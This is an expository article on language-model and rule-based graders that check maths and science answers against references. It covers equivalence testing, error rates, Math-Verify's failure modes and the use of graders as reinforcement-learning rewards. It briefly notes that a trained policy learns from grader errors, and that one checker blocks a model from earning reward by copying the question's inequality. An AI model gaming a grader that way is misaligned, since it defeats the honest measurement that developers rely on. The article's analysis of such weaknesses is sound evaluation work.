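# Reasoning graders: language models that check STEM answers against a reference

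## The grading task and the kinds of grader

A reasoning grader is a language model that marks other language models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and engineering. It reads the question, a reference answer that is treated as correct, and the other model's answer. It then compares the two answers in writing and gives a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Developers started using these graders because older hand-written programs, which compare strings and formulas, tend to fail when a correct answer is written in an unexpected form.

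*AutoVerifier* (2026), a paper on graders that mix code with a language model, defines the task as determining whether a candidate response is correct, given the question and a reference answer. A grader is a function r(q, a*, y), where q is the question, a* is the reference answer stored with it, and y is the response, meaning everything the model being graded wrote, including its final answer. The function's value, called the verdict, is 1 if the grader accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it.

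Li, Li and colleagues (2025) include this physics question, slightly adapted here, in *VerifyBench*. A particle starts from rest at (10, 0) with constant acceleration, 6 units along x and 4 along y. What is the equation of its path? The reference answer is y = 2x/3 − 20/3. A response that works through the motion and ends with 3y = 2x − 20 should get a 1, since multiplying the reference by 3 gives the same line. A response that ends with y = 2x/3 + 20/3 should get a 0, although it differs from the reference by only one character.

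Graders differ in how much of the response y they receive. In the formal set-up of Li and colleagues, an extraction routine may first pull out the final answer, for instance the contents of the model's last LaTeX box, and pass only that to the judging step. Otherwise the judging step receives the whole response, which averages 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) in their data. In both cases the final answer determines the grade, so their annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different one at the end.

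A grader's verdicts have two main uses, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives both as reasons to care how reliable the grader is. One is scoring benchmarks, where a model's score is the share of its responses that the grader accepts. The other is supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy.

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes its most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the policy writes a group of responses, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts two of eight responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation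 is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The update then makes the policy more likely to write responses like the accepted two and less likely to write responses like the other six. If all eight get the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from the group. Over many questions, the procedure increases the expected value of r(q, a*, y). This reward depends only on the grader's verdict, so the policy learns from the grader's mistakes as readily as from its correct verdicts.

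### Kinds of grader

A rule-based checker is ordinary code that extracts the final answer, normalises it (for example, by stripping spaces or turning fractions into a standard form) and compares it with the reference using string comparison, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Most papers use Math-Verify, an open-source library. For the particle question, a rule-based checker has to parse both answers as equations and detect that one is a multiple of the other. If its programmers did not provide for that, it rejects a correct answer.

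A direct grader is a language model that gives its verdict without first writing any reasoning. One type has an added output layer, called a scalar head, that turns the model's internal state into a single number. The *Kimi k1.5* technical report (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a grader of this type, trained on about 800,000 examples, that takes the question, the reference answer and the response as input. The other type keeps the model's normal output and produces a single verdict token. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) use CompassVerifier this way in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. It predicts A for correct, B for incorrect or C for invalid, and they use the probability of A as a graded score.

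A reasoning grader writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The Kimi Team also trained one of these, on the same three inputs and an equally large set of examples, and it produces a step-by-step comparison followed by a verdict in a fixed format. A direct grader has to do all its work in the single pass that yields the score or the verdict token. A reasoning grader's own text becomes input for what it writes next, so it can multiply an equation through by 3 in one line and match the result to the reference in the next. This uses more computation per verdict and requires a long enough output limit. When Li and colleagues capped graders' output at eight tokens, the Qwen3 models and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all of which normally reason at length first, returned no valid verdicts.

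In practice, people combine these kinds of grader. *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, a training paper from October 2026, matches mathematical answers symbolically and uses a language model only when the reference answer is a free-form description that no matcher can handle.

Terms for graders are used inconsistently. "Verifier" is the most common, but Gupta and Joshi also use it for unit tests that run a program and for software that checks formal proofs. "Reward model" used to mean a model that scores a response without a reference, typically to rank it against another response, but the Kimi Team use the term for graders that do see the reference. "Judge" usually means a general-purpose model that has been prompted to grade but not trained for it. Readers can't tell from any of these terms whether a grader sees a reference answer or writes any reasoning, which are the two things they most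 need to know.

### From solving to comparing

Early language-model judges had no reference answer and graded mathematics poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that they misgraded even basic problems that they could solve. When the judge first answered the question independently and was then shown that answer as a reference alongside the response, its failure rate fell from 70% to 15%. The judge's own answer could be wrong, so the gain probably came from solving the problem without seeing the response, whose errors could otherwise mislead the judge. *LiveBench* (2024) tested judges without references on competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and found their error rates too high for scoring. It acknowledges that a judge with access to the true answer would "of course" be able to grade them.

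Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, changed how people train such models. The standard verifier at the time was a classifier with a scalar head, used mainly to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model by ordinary next-token prediction to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because the verdict is itself a token, the model can write other text before it. A second version therefore wrote a step-by-step check of the solution before giving its verdict, and its score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 independently sampled checks. Both versions also trained on correct solutions, on the idea that learning to solve problems helps a model learn to check solutions.

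The direct version did about as well as the classifier or slightly better. The version with written checks did clearly better than either. Using it to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 73% to 93.4%.

These verifiers judged solutions without a reference at test time. The team used reference solutions only to make the training data. A language model wrote example checks with a reference solution in view, and the team discarded the checks that reached the wrong verdict, then removed the reference from the verifier's input. One example problem asks how much Tim saves by replacing a 60-dollar cable package with Netflix, at 10 dollars, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost 10 dollars each before a 20% bundling discount. The candidate solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars and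 answers 42. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier, which had to find the mistake by redoing that part of the problem, recomputed the bundle at 16 dollars and gave the solution 0.0015.

A grader given the reference answer, 34, doesn't need information about what streaming services cost. It only has to find the final answer in the response, 42, and recognize that it differs from 34. In the particle question, a grader without a reference has to integrate the acceleration twice and eliminate time, whereas a grader with one only has to rearrange an equation. A reference thus turns solving into comparing, which still takes more or less work depending on how many ways the same answer can be written.

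Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps by running the same models with and without it in the prompt. They used a second, unrelated benchmark also called *VerifyBench*, which has 2,000 responses, half correct and half incorrect. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 94.0% to 75.8%. The smallest model they tried, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% both times, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a reference helps only a model that can carry out the comparison.

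Hariri and colleagues report a gap in the same direction on 104,160 responses to competition problems. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC was 0.983 for CompassVerifier with the reference and 0.871 for a different model without it. I would give these numbers less weight if they stood alone, because the two graders differ in more than access to the reference, and a rule-based checker decided which responses were correct by comparing them with that same reference.

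### Three questions about correctness

The graders described here judge a response correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. They don't check whether the reference answer is right or whether the reasoning behind the final answer is sound.

Some grading prompts explicitly define the task as matching the reference. The prompt in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) instructs the model that "the reference answer is always correct and the question is perfectly valid", and that it should compare only final answers and accept a match whether or not the reasoning is sound. Other prompts are less clear. The one in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* asks whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer", but no answer can meet both conditions when the reference is wrong.

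References are wrong often enough to matter. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. A revision could be to the wording of the question or the worked solution, so not all 1,143 items had wrong reference answers. On the items where the question or the reference answer had been faulty, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repair. Where the reference answer was wrong, even a grader that compared answers perfectly would have rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones that matched it.

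The particle question shows how a grader can accept a response with unsound reasoning. Distance from rest under constant acceleration is half the acceleration times the time squared. If a response omits the half in both coordinates, its particle moves too fast but along the same line, so the final answer matches the reference and the grader accepts it. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate responses to 2,500 science and engineering prompts and found that 16.98% combined a right answer with a flawed derivation.

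They then built a benchmark with two labels per response, one for the answer alone and one for the answer and derivation together. CompassVerifier-32B agreed with the answer label 88.7% of the time and with the combined label 73.3% of the time. Its task was to compare answers, so the lower figure doesn't mean it compares them badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to check the derivation too, reached 91.5% and 88.6%. The benchmark keeps only responses on which a screening model gave conflicting judgments over eight tries, so none of these percentages describes ordinary responses. The Kimi Team dealt with the problem by filtering their training questions, removing multiple-choice questions, true/false questions, proofs, and any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning.

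### Counting a grader's errors

To measure a grader, researchers collect responses that people have already labelled correct or incorrect and compare the verdicts with the labels. A false positive is an incorrect response that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi note that these terms depend on what the label is for: if it covers the reasoning too, a lucky right answer becomes a false positive. With labels for the final answer only, invented counts for 1,000 responses might look like this:

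| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| Grader rejects | 20 | 570 | 590 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the labels, (380 + 570) / 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 380 / 410, or about 93%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, 380 / 400, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, 30 / 600, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, 20 / 400. Both are 5% here, and the false negative rate is always 1 minus recall.

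Precision depends on the model being graded as well as on the grader. If both error rates stay at 5% but a weaker model gets only 100 of the 1,000 questions right, the grader accepts 95 correct responses and 45 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is still 95%, but its precision drops to 68%, so nearly a third of the rewards go to wrong answers.

Graders also differ in which of the two kinds of error they make. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 mathematical gradings by each of three models. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a false positive rate of 4% and no false negatives. All the errors involved units. The sample is small, and since the rates are whole numbers, they may be percentages of all 100 gradings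 rather than of the incorrect or correct responses among them. Still, Gemma and GPT-4o would look similar if judged by accuracy alone, even though all of Gemma's errors were accepting wrong answers and all of GPT-4o's were rejecting correct ones.

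## When two differently written answers are the same

Most answers in mathematics and science can be written in several ways, so whether a final answer matches the reference isn't always obvious. Often the two are the same object in different notation. But a good marker also accepts some answers that aren't equal to the reference and rejects some that are.

### Kinds of equivalent answers

In each row of this table, both answers denote the same thing.

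| Kind of answer | Reference answer | Same answer, written differently |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 524288 | 2¹⁹ |
| Algebraic expression | a² − 4 | (a + 2)(a − 2) |
| Angle | π/6 | 30° |
| Quantity with a unit | 7.16 mm | 7160 μm |
| Equation | y = 2x/3 − 20/3 | 3y = 2x − 20 |
| Inequality | −2x < 6 | x > −3 |
| Interval | [0, 1] | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Set | {−1, 1} | the solutions of x² = 1 |
| Matrix | rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1) | 1/2 times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) |
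| Piecewise function | x for x ≥ 0, −x for x < 0 | √(x²) |
| Chemical compound | ethanol | CCO |

The test for sameness depends on the kind of answer. Two numbers or expressions are equal if their difference is zero. Two equations are equivalent if they have the same solutions, so multiplying both sides by 3 gives an equivalent equation, whereas multiplying an expression by 3 changes it. Two sets are equal if they have the same elements in any order, but two matrices must have equal entries in every position. The intervals [0, 1] and [0, 1) are different because only the first contains 1. Two piecewise functions are equal if they give the same value for every input, even if they divide the inputs differently. The function in the table could use −x at zero instead of x, since both give 0 there.

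*Reasoning over mathematical objects* presents Principia, a collection of graduate-level problems from Meta researchers. The answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The researchers left out numerical and multiple-choice answers, which are easy to grade. In one example, the answer is a probability density. The reference has the factors 1/(2π), 1/(1 + v²) and e^(−u/2), while the response is a single fraction with the denominator 2π(v² + 1). In another, the reference is −4ni and the response is −4in.

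In a third example, the reference contains an infinite product over an index n, and the response has the same product over m. The index is a placeholder, so renaming it doesn't change the product. Renaming an ordinary variable is riskier. If a response to the particle question from the previous section gave the path as 3q = 2p − 20, a marker would have to guess that p and q stand for x and y.

Other sciences add their own notations. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCI-VerifyBench, a benchmark with 500 items each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering. In each subject, 150 items are reference answers that language models rewrote using a list of transformations for that subject. The mathematics list includes factoring, partial fractions and trigonometric identities, and the physics list adds unit conversion. The chemistry transformations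 convert between common names, systematic names, molecular formulas and SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol can be written as EtOH, C2H5OH, CCO or OCC. For a folded RNA molecule, the string (((...))) uses matching brackets to show which bases pair up, and the list of pairs (1,9), (2,8), (3,7) gives the same information.

To compare such answers, a grader has to know the notation. One chemistry example in the benchmark's documentation gives a SMILES string as the reference and several candidate rewrites. The last candidate looks similar but has three nitrogen atoms where the reference has four, so it is a different molecule. Different molecules can also share a molecular formula, because a formula only counts atoms. C2H4O2 is correct for acetic acid, but also for methyl formate.

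Some of the listed transformations change the answer. They turn the interval [0, 2] into the set {0, 1, 2}, and sin x into the approximation x − x³/3!. One example lists "high yield", "80–90%" and even "trace product" as equivalents of an 85% reaction yield. But the lists were only used to generate candidates. Five language models helped to remove the clearly invalid ones, and experts labelled the rest, counting two answers as equivalent if each could be transformed into the other. That rule excludes {0, 1, 2}, because the interval can't be recovered from it. It doesn't settle whether 3.14159, which is also on the list, is an acceptable way to write π.

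### Testing whether two expressions are equal

One method is to rewrite both answers in a standard form and check whether the results match. For polynomials, this means multiplying out the brackets, collecting like terms and putting them in a fixed order. For example, (a + 2)(a − 2) becomes a² − 2a + 2a − 4, and then a² − 4. Every polynomial has exactly one such form, so with enough time the method always gives the right verdict.

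Systems that mark students' homework have used versions of this method for years. One such system is STACK, whose documentation page *Equivalence answer tests* describes tests that range from strict to lenient. The strictest accepts only answers with an identical structure. A looser one ignores the order of terms and factors. The most commonly used test simplifies the difference between the two answers and accepts the student's answer if the result is zero.

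To compare two equations, STACK moves all the terms of each to one side and divides one resulting expression by the other. The two forms of the particle's path give 3y − 2x + 20 and y − 2x/3 + 20/3. Their ratio is the constant 3, so the equations are equivalent. This test is stricter than comparing solutions because it also counts how many times each solution occurs. It would treat x = 1 and (x − 1)² = 0 as different, although 1 is the only solution of both.

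Rewriting can be slow, since expanding (x − a)¹⁰⁰ produces 101 terms. Software can also miss equalities that its simplification rules don't cover. By default, STACK treats the sets {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different, though both contain the same number. According to its documentation, question-writers should apply an extra simplification in such cases but not build it into the test, because it would expand other answers until the system broke.

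A second method substitutes random numbers for the variables. If the two expressions give different values at any point where both are defined, they aren't equal. If they agree at several random points, they probably are. WeBWorK, another homework system, marks answers this way. *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2010) calls the technique "unreasonably effective" for calculus and the mathematics that leads up to it.

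For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma says how probable a mistake is. Let P be the difference between two polynomials in n variables, and suppose that P isn't zero. Let d be its degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. Choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set of numbers S, which has |S| members. Then

Pr[P(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0] ≤ d/|S|.

Suppose the reference is (a + 2)(a − 2) and a response gives (a − 2)². The difference is 4a − 8, which has degree 1 and is zero only at a = 2. A tester who picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random will wrongly accept the response with probability 1/100. With five independent picks, the probability is one in ten billion. Picking from a larger set reduces it further.

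The proof starts with one variable, where a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so a random value from S is a root with probability at most d/|S|. With more variables, we can group the terms by powers of the first variable, whose highest power is i. The coefficient of that power is a non-zero polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most d − i. Assuming the lemma holds for fewer variables, the random values make this coefficient zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If they don't, a polynomial of degree i in the first variable remains, and it is zero with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

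Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, writes that without randomness, a tester who could only evaluate the polynomial might need (d + 1)ⁿ points, which is 161,051 for degree 10 and five variables. Lipton and Richard DeMillo published a weaker bound, dn/|S|, in 1978. Lipton credits the stronger bound to Jack Schwartz's 1980 paper, but a commenter on Lipton's post objects that the paper proves a more refined result and never states the bound in its familiar form.

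The lemma gives no guarantee for expressions with sines or exponentials. For example, sin(πx) is zero only at whole numbers, so a tester who tried only whole numbers would mistake it for zero everywhere. Computers also round, so a result of 10⁻¹⁶ might be a true zero or a tiny real difference.

A third method is to prove that the answers are equal. The STACK documentation gives an example from the sixteenth-century mathematician Cardano that STACK's main test can't handle: the cube root of (√108 + 10) minus the cube root of (√108 − 10). Numerically, this is about 2. It is exactly 2 because (1 + √3)³ = 10 + 6√3 = √108 + 10 and (√3 − 1)³ = √108 − 10, so the expression equals (1 + √3) − (√3 − 1). The proof is short, but someone has to think of trying 1 + √3. A reasoning grader can attempt this kind of argument in its written comparison. Zheng and colleagues prompt their grader to check algebraic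 equivalence step by step and, if it is still uncertain, to test several numerical values.

No method works for every pair of expressions. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states this precisely for expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x, using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. No algorithm can decide, for every such expression E, whether E = 0. Daniel Richardson published the result in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). The sine function is central to the result because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, which lets these expressions encode questions about whether equations have whole-number solutions. No algorithm can answer all of those questions.

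No grader can always tell whether two equations have the same real solutions. Richardson also proved, as Laczkovich recounts in *Elementary functions*, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary elementary function f has a real root. Such a grader could decide this by comparing f(x) = 0 with 0 = 1, which has no solutions.

A language model running with fixed settings is a program, so the theorem applies to reasoning graders as well as algebra software. It implies that any grader will give a wrong verdict, or none, on some pairs of expressions, but not that these pairs turn up in examinations. Cardano's expression causes one particular program to fail, but three lines of algebra are enough to settle it. On ordinary STEM answers, graders are more likely to fail because of missing rules, lack of time or algebra mistakes.

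### When equality is the wrong test

The integral of sin x cos x has two common answers. Substituting u = sin x gives (sin² x)/2, while rewriting the integrand as (sin 2x)/2 gives −(cos 2x)/4. Both are correct, because both have the derivative sin x cos x. But since cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin² x, the second is always 1/4 less than the first, so a grader that tested for equality would reject whichever one wasn't the reference. STACK has a separate test for such questions, which differentiates the two answers and compares the results.

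If the question asks for the antiderivative that is zero at x = 0, only the first answer is correct. If it asks for the general antiderivative, both need an added constant. Teachers can choose to enforce this with STACK's *AddConst* test, which accepts exp(x) + c and rejects exp(x) alone.

Many other questions have more than one correct answer. Bradford and colleagues mention a teacher who expects the eigenvector (1, 2, 3) and receives (17, 34, 51), which is also correct because any non-zero multiple of an eigenvector is an eigenvector too. SCI-VerifyBench's biology list includes questions asking for an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape, and different sequences can do so. In these cases, the grader has to check whether the response satisfies the question. This takes a line or two of algebra for an integral or an eigenvector. For an RNA sequence, it could require predicting how the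 molecule folds, and the reference answer helps much less than usual.

Equality can also depend on what kind of object the question is about. (x² − 1)/(x − 1) simplifies to x + 1, and algebra courses usually treat the two as interchangeable. As functions of a real number, they differ at x = 1, where the first is undefined and the second is 2. The answer x + 1 would therefore be acceptable if the question asked for a simplified expression, but not if it asked where the function is defined. Zheng and colleagues' grading prompt explicitly lists a similar pair, (x² − 1)/(x + 1) and x − 1, as equivalent.

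Rounding raises the same issue. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ by about 0.0016. The first is wrong if the problem asks for an exact value, but it can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. In another example, the answer is a torque of 6.79 newton metres and the response gives only the number 6.79. *AutoVerifier* accepts this if the question specifies the unit and the response has a single final number. If the question doesn't specify the unit, the number could mean several different torques.

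Sometimes a response equals the reference but is still wrong because the question asked for a particular form. A student asked to factorise x² − 1 could answer x² − 1 or 1 × (x² − 1), and an equality test would accept either. Similarly, the chemistry example asks for the SMILES version of a systematic name, and one of the candidate rewrites is that same name copied from the question, which identifies the right molecule but doesn't answer the question.

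Even when a question names a form, the name can be ambiguous. Bradford and colleagues use the polynomial x⁸ + 16x⁴ + 48 to show five things a teacher might mean by "factorise", each giving a product equal to the original. Any non-trivial product might do, such as (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ + 12). The teacher might want factors that can't be split further with integer coefficients, in which case x⁴ + 4 has to become (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). Allowing real coefficients splits x⁴ + 12 as well, and the other two versions use complex numbers.

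To deal with this, they sort the rules of algebra by how much they matter to the question. A student may leave some rules unapplied without penalty, such as the one that turns b + a into a + b. Others are "venial", meaning the student should have applied them but they aren't the point of the exercise. The rest are "fatal", because the question was testing them. If a student multiplies two matrices and leaves one entry as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, the omission is venial, and the answer might lose a mark. If a student differentiates a product and leaves a derivative unevaluated, the omission is fatal. The same rule can be in different groups in different courses. A grader that returns only 1 or 0 can't give partial credit, so its designer has to decide whether each venial omission makes an answer wrong.

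### Facts and marking conventions

Some questions about whether two answers match are matters of fact, such as whether 2¹⁹ is 524288, whether two SMILES strings encode the same molecule, or whether two functions have the same derivative. A grader that gets one of these wrong has made a mistake under any marking scheme. But someone has to choose how many digits are enough, whether a response may omit the unit or the constant of integration, whether a single missing point matters, and which form counts as finished. After those choices are made, most verdicts are matters of fact again. For example, 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π with a tolerance of 0.01 but not with a tolerance of 0.001.

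A tolerance also means that matching is no longer transitive. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But with a tolerance of 0.05, 1.00 matches 1.04 and 1.04 matches 1.08, while 1.00 doesn't match 1.08. The Principia team ran into violations of transitivity while generating reference answers for their training problems. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, answer each problem eight times and then judge every pair of answers for equivalence. Some verdicts made A equivalent to B and B to C, but not A to C. For exact mathematical objects, at least one of those three verdicts must be wrong. The team therefore kept a pairing only if it was sufficiently consistent with the verdicts on the other answers, and accepted a reference answer only if at least five of the eight answers ended up in one group.

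Whoever writes the grading prompt makes many of these choices. Zheng and colleagues tell the grader to accept numbers that agree within rounding, but they don't specify how closely. They also tell it to reject an answer that gets only some of its parts right, and to allow the parts in any order unless the question specifies one. Other teams could reasonably choose differently, and the same response could then get a different verdict.

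Human markers don't always agree either. For another part of Principia, two annotators judged each of 200 pairs of answers and could answer "I don't know". The team kept the 168 pairs on which both gave the same verdict and dropped the other 32. The team had chosen hard pairs, on which a rule-based checker and a language model disagreed, so markers probably disagree less often on ordinary answers. *AutoVerifier* reports a manual review of 80 cases in which its final grader still disagreed with the benchmark labels. The reviewers attributed 27 to the grader and 53 to faulty labels or ambiguity. They may have been lenient because they were reviewing their own system, but even a stricter count would probably leave some cases where the grader and the label follow different conventions.

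## Rule-based checkers and the correct answers they reject

Programmers have to set a rule-based checker's marking conventions in advance, usually in code that doesn't take the question as input. In Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the grading function receives only the parsed reference answer and the parsed response.

### How Math-Verify reaches a verdict

Math-Verify first finds the final answer by searching the response with a list of text patterns, starting with the most specific answer formats. If a pattern matches in several places, Math-Verify starts at the last match and works backward. It keeps the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. By default, it looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions such as 1/2, but it recognizes LaTeX only inside delimiters, such as dollar signs or a box command.

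Next, it removes LaTeX commands that only affect appearance, repairs some malformed fractions, turns 10% into 0.1 and x = 1 into 1, and drops units, so that 10 cm becomes 10. A parser then converts the result into an object in SymPy, a Python algebra library.

In the last step, Math-Verify compares the two answers, first as strings and then by structure, so that a + b matches b + a. If that fails, it compares numbers to a specified precision and checks whether the difference between the expressions simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals and matrices have their own rules, and a time limit stops long computations.

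A checker can reject a correct answer at any of these steps. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples from an older checker that the company had used for its public ranking of open models. That checker looked for the words "Final answer is", so it found no answer in a response that ended with "So it's" and a fraction. It couldn't parse 100% or a matrix, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. When Hugging Face re-graded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, their scores on 1,324 hard competition problems rose by 4.66 percentage points on average. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because they usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old checker couldn't read. Higher scores don't prove better grading, since a checker that accepted every answer would give the highest scores, but the old checker was clearly wrong in these examples.

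*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives an example that is harder to fix. The question asks at how many points the diagonals of a convex n-sided polygon cross, if no three diagonals meet at one point. Each crossing corresponds to a choice of four corners, so the answer is the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The reference answer writes this as C_n^4 (subscript n, superscript 4). The response gives the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, and both equal 5 for a pentagon.

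If Math-Verify graded this response, it could find the formula but would probably parse the reference incorrectly. The PyPI page for *latex2sympy2_extended*, the parser that Math-Verify uses, lists subscripts as part of a variable's name and ^ as the sign for a power. Under those rules, C_n^4 is a variable called C_n raised to the fourth power. SymPy would then subtract a polynomial in n from it and nothing would cancel, so the checker would reject a correct answer.

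A programmer could add a rule that reads C_n^4 as a number of combinations. But the rule would misread the expression when C_n is a constant and 4 is a power, and only the question shows which meaning applies. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the question asks for an angle, and the reference is π/4 while the response is 45°. A checker that drops the degree sign as a unit would compare 45 with about 0.785.

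Some rejections are deliberate. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify rejects the response 1 < x < 2, although it accepts (1, 2) when the reference is 1 < x < 2. Hugging Face added this restriction so that a model asked to solve an inequality can't earn a reward by copying the inequality. Users can turn it off.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured the recall of three rule-based checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The questions came from four mathematics datasets and one general-science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. The table gives recall as a percentage.

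| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 47 |

Precision on mathematics rounded to 99% or 100%. The paper's main recall figures, an average of 86% and a low of 78%, are for the VERL checker alone, which relies mainly on string matching and doesn't parse LaTeX. The other two checkers parse LaTeX, and they rejected 7% or 8% of correct mathematical answers on average. On general science, even the best of the three rejected 42% of correct answers.

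GPT-4o supplied the labels for these measurements. Two people checked its labelling by independently labelling 1,000 responses, 200 from each dataset. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A few wrong labels can noticeably change a miss rate as low as Math-Verify's 5% of correct answers on the Math dataset, but they can't explain a miss rate of 53% on general science.

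Recall fell as the graded model got stronger. Math-Verify averaged 92% recall on responses from two distilled DeepSeek reasoning models and did better on responses from two weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving complex problems that weaker ones can't, because the answers to those problems are harder for rules to match. With only four models, this effect is hard to separate from differences in how the models format their answers. All four are weak by the standards of late 2026, so recall on current models' responses could be even lower.

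In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the correct answers among responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They graded these with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in reinforcement learning code, and kept the 226,000 rejected responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models then regraded each response, and both found the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. The team reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

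The 38% in *TinyV* is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract presents it as a share of all responses, so the false negative rate must be much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, of which about 774,000 were outside the rejected group. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of those, it missed roughly 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The true rate is higher if many of the 774,000 had no boxed answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from another study, in which a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

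Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the wrongly rejected answers by cause. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response, as when the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the response is "odd". Formatting came second and mathematical notation third. For some of the listed types, whether the answer is correct depends on marking conventions, such as whether to accept 1.3% when the reference is 1.27%. The prompt for the two judging models may have encouraged leniency, because it asked whether an answer was "essentially correct" and all four of its worked examples were correct answers. But the team counted an answer as wrongly rejected only if both models accepted it, and they didn't check by hand for correct answers that either model had missed.

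### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

All these counts depend on someone's judgment of which responses are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, or replacing one LaTeX fraction command with another. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has made a mistake, so nobody needs to label anything. Xin also made rewrites that do change the meaning, to test for false positives. The audit covered 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and produced 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

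The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each configuration accepted, counting only the kinds that Xin judged it was meant to handle.

| Configuration | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

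The SymPy cascade tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison and then symbolic algebra. It never rejected an equivalent rewrite. All its failures were crashes or parsing errors, after which it gave no verdict. A training program would probably treat a missing verdict as a 0, the same as a rejection, but the programmer has to fix it by extending the parser and can leave the comparison alone.

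Trivial differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its LaTeX-only configuration and 74.1% in the other. Both configurations accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. They disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs.

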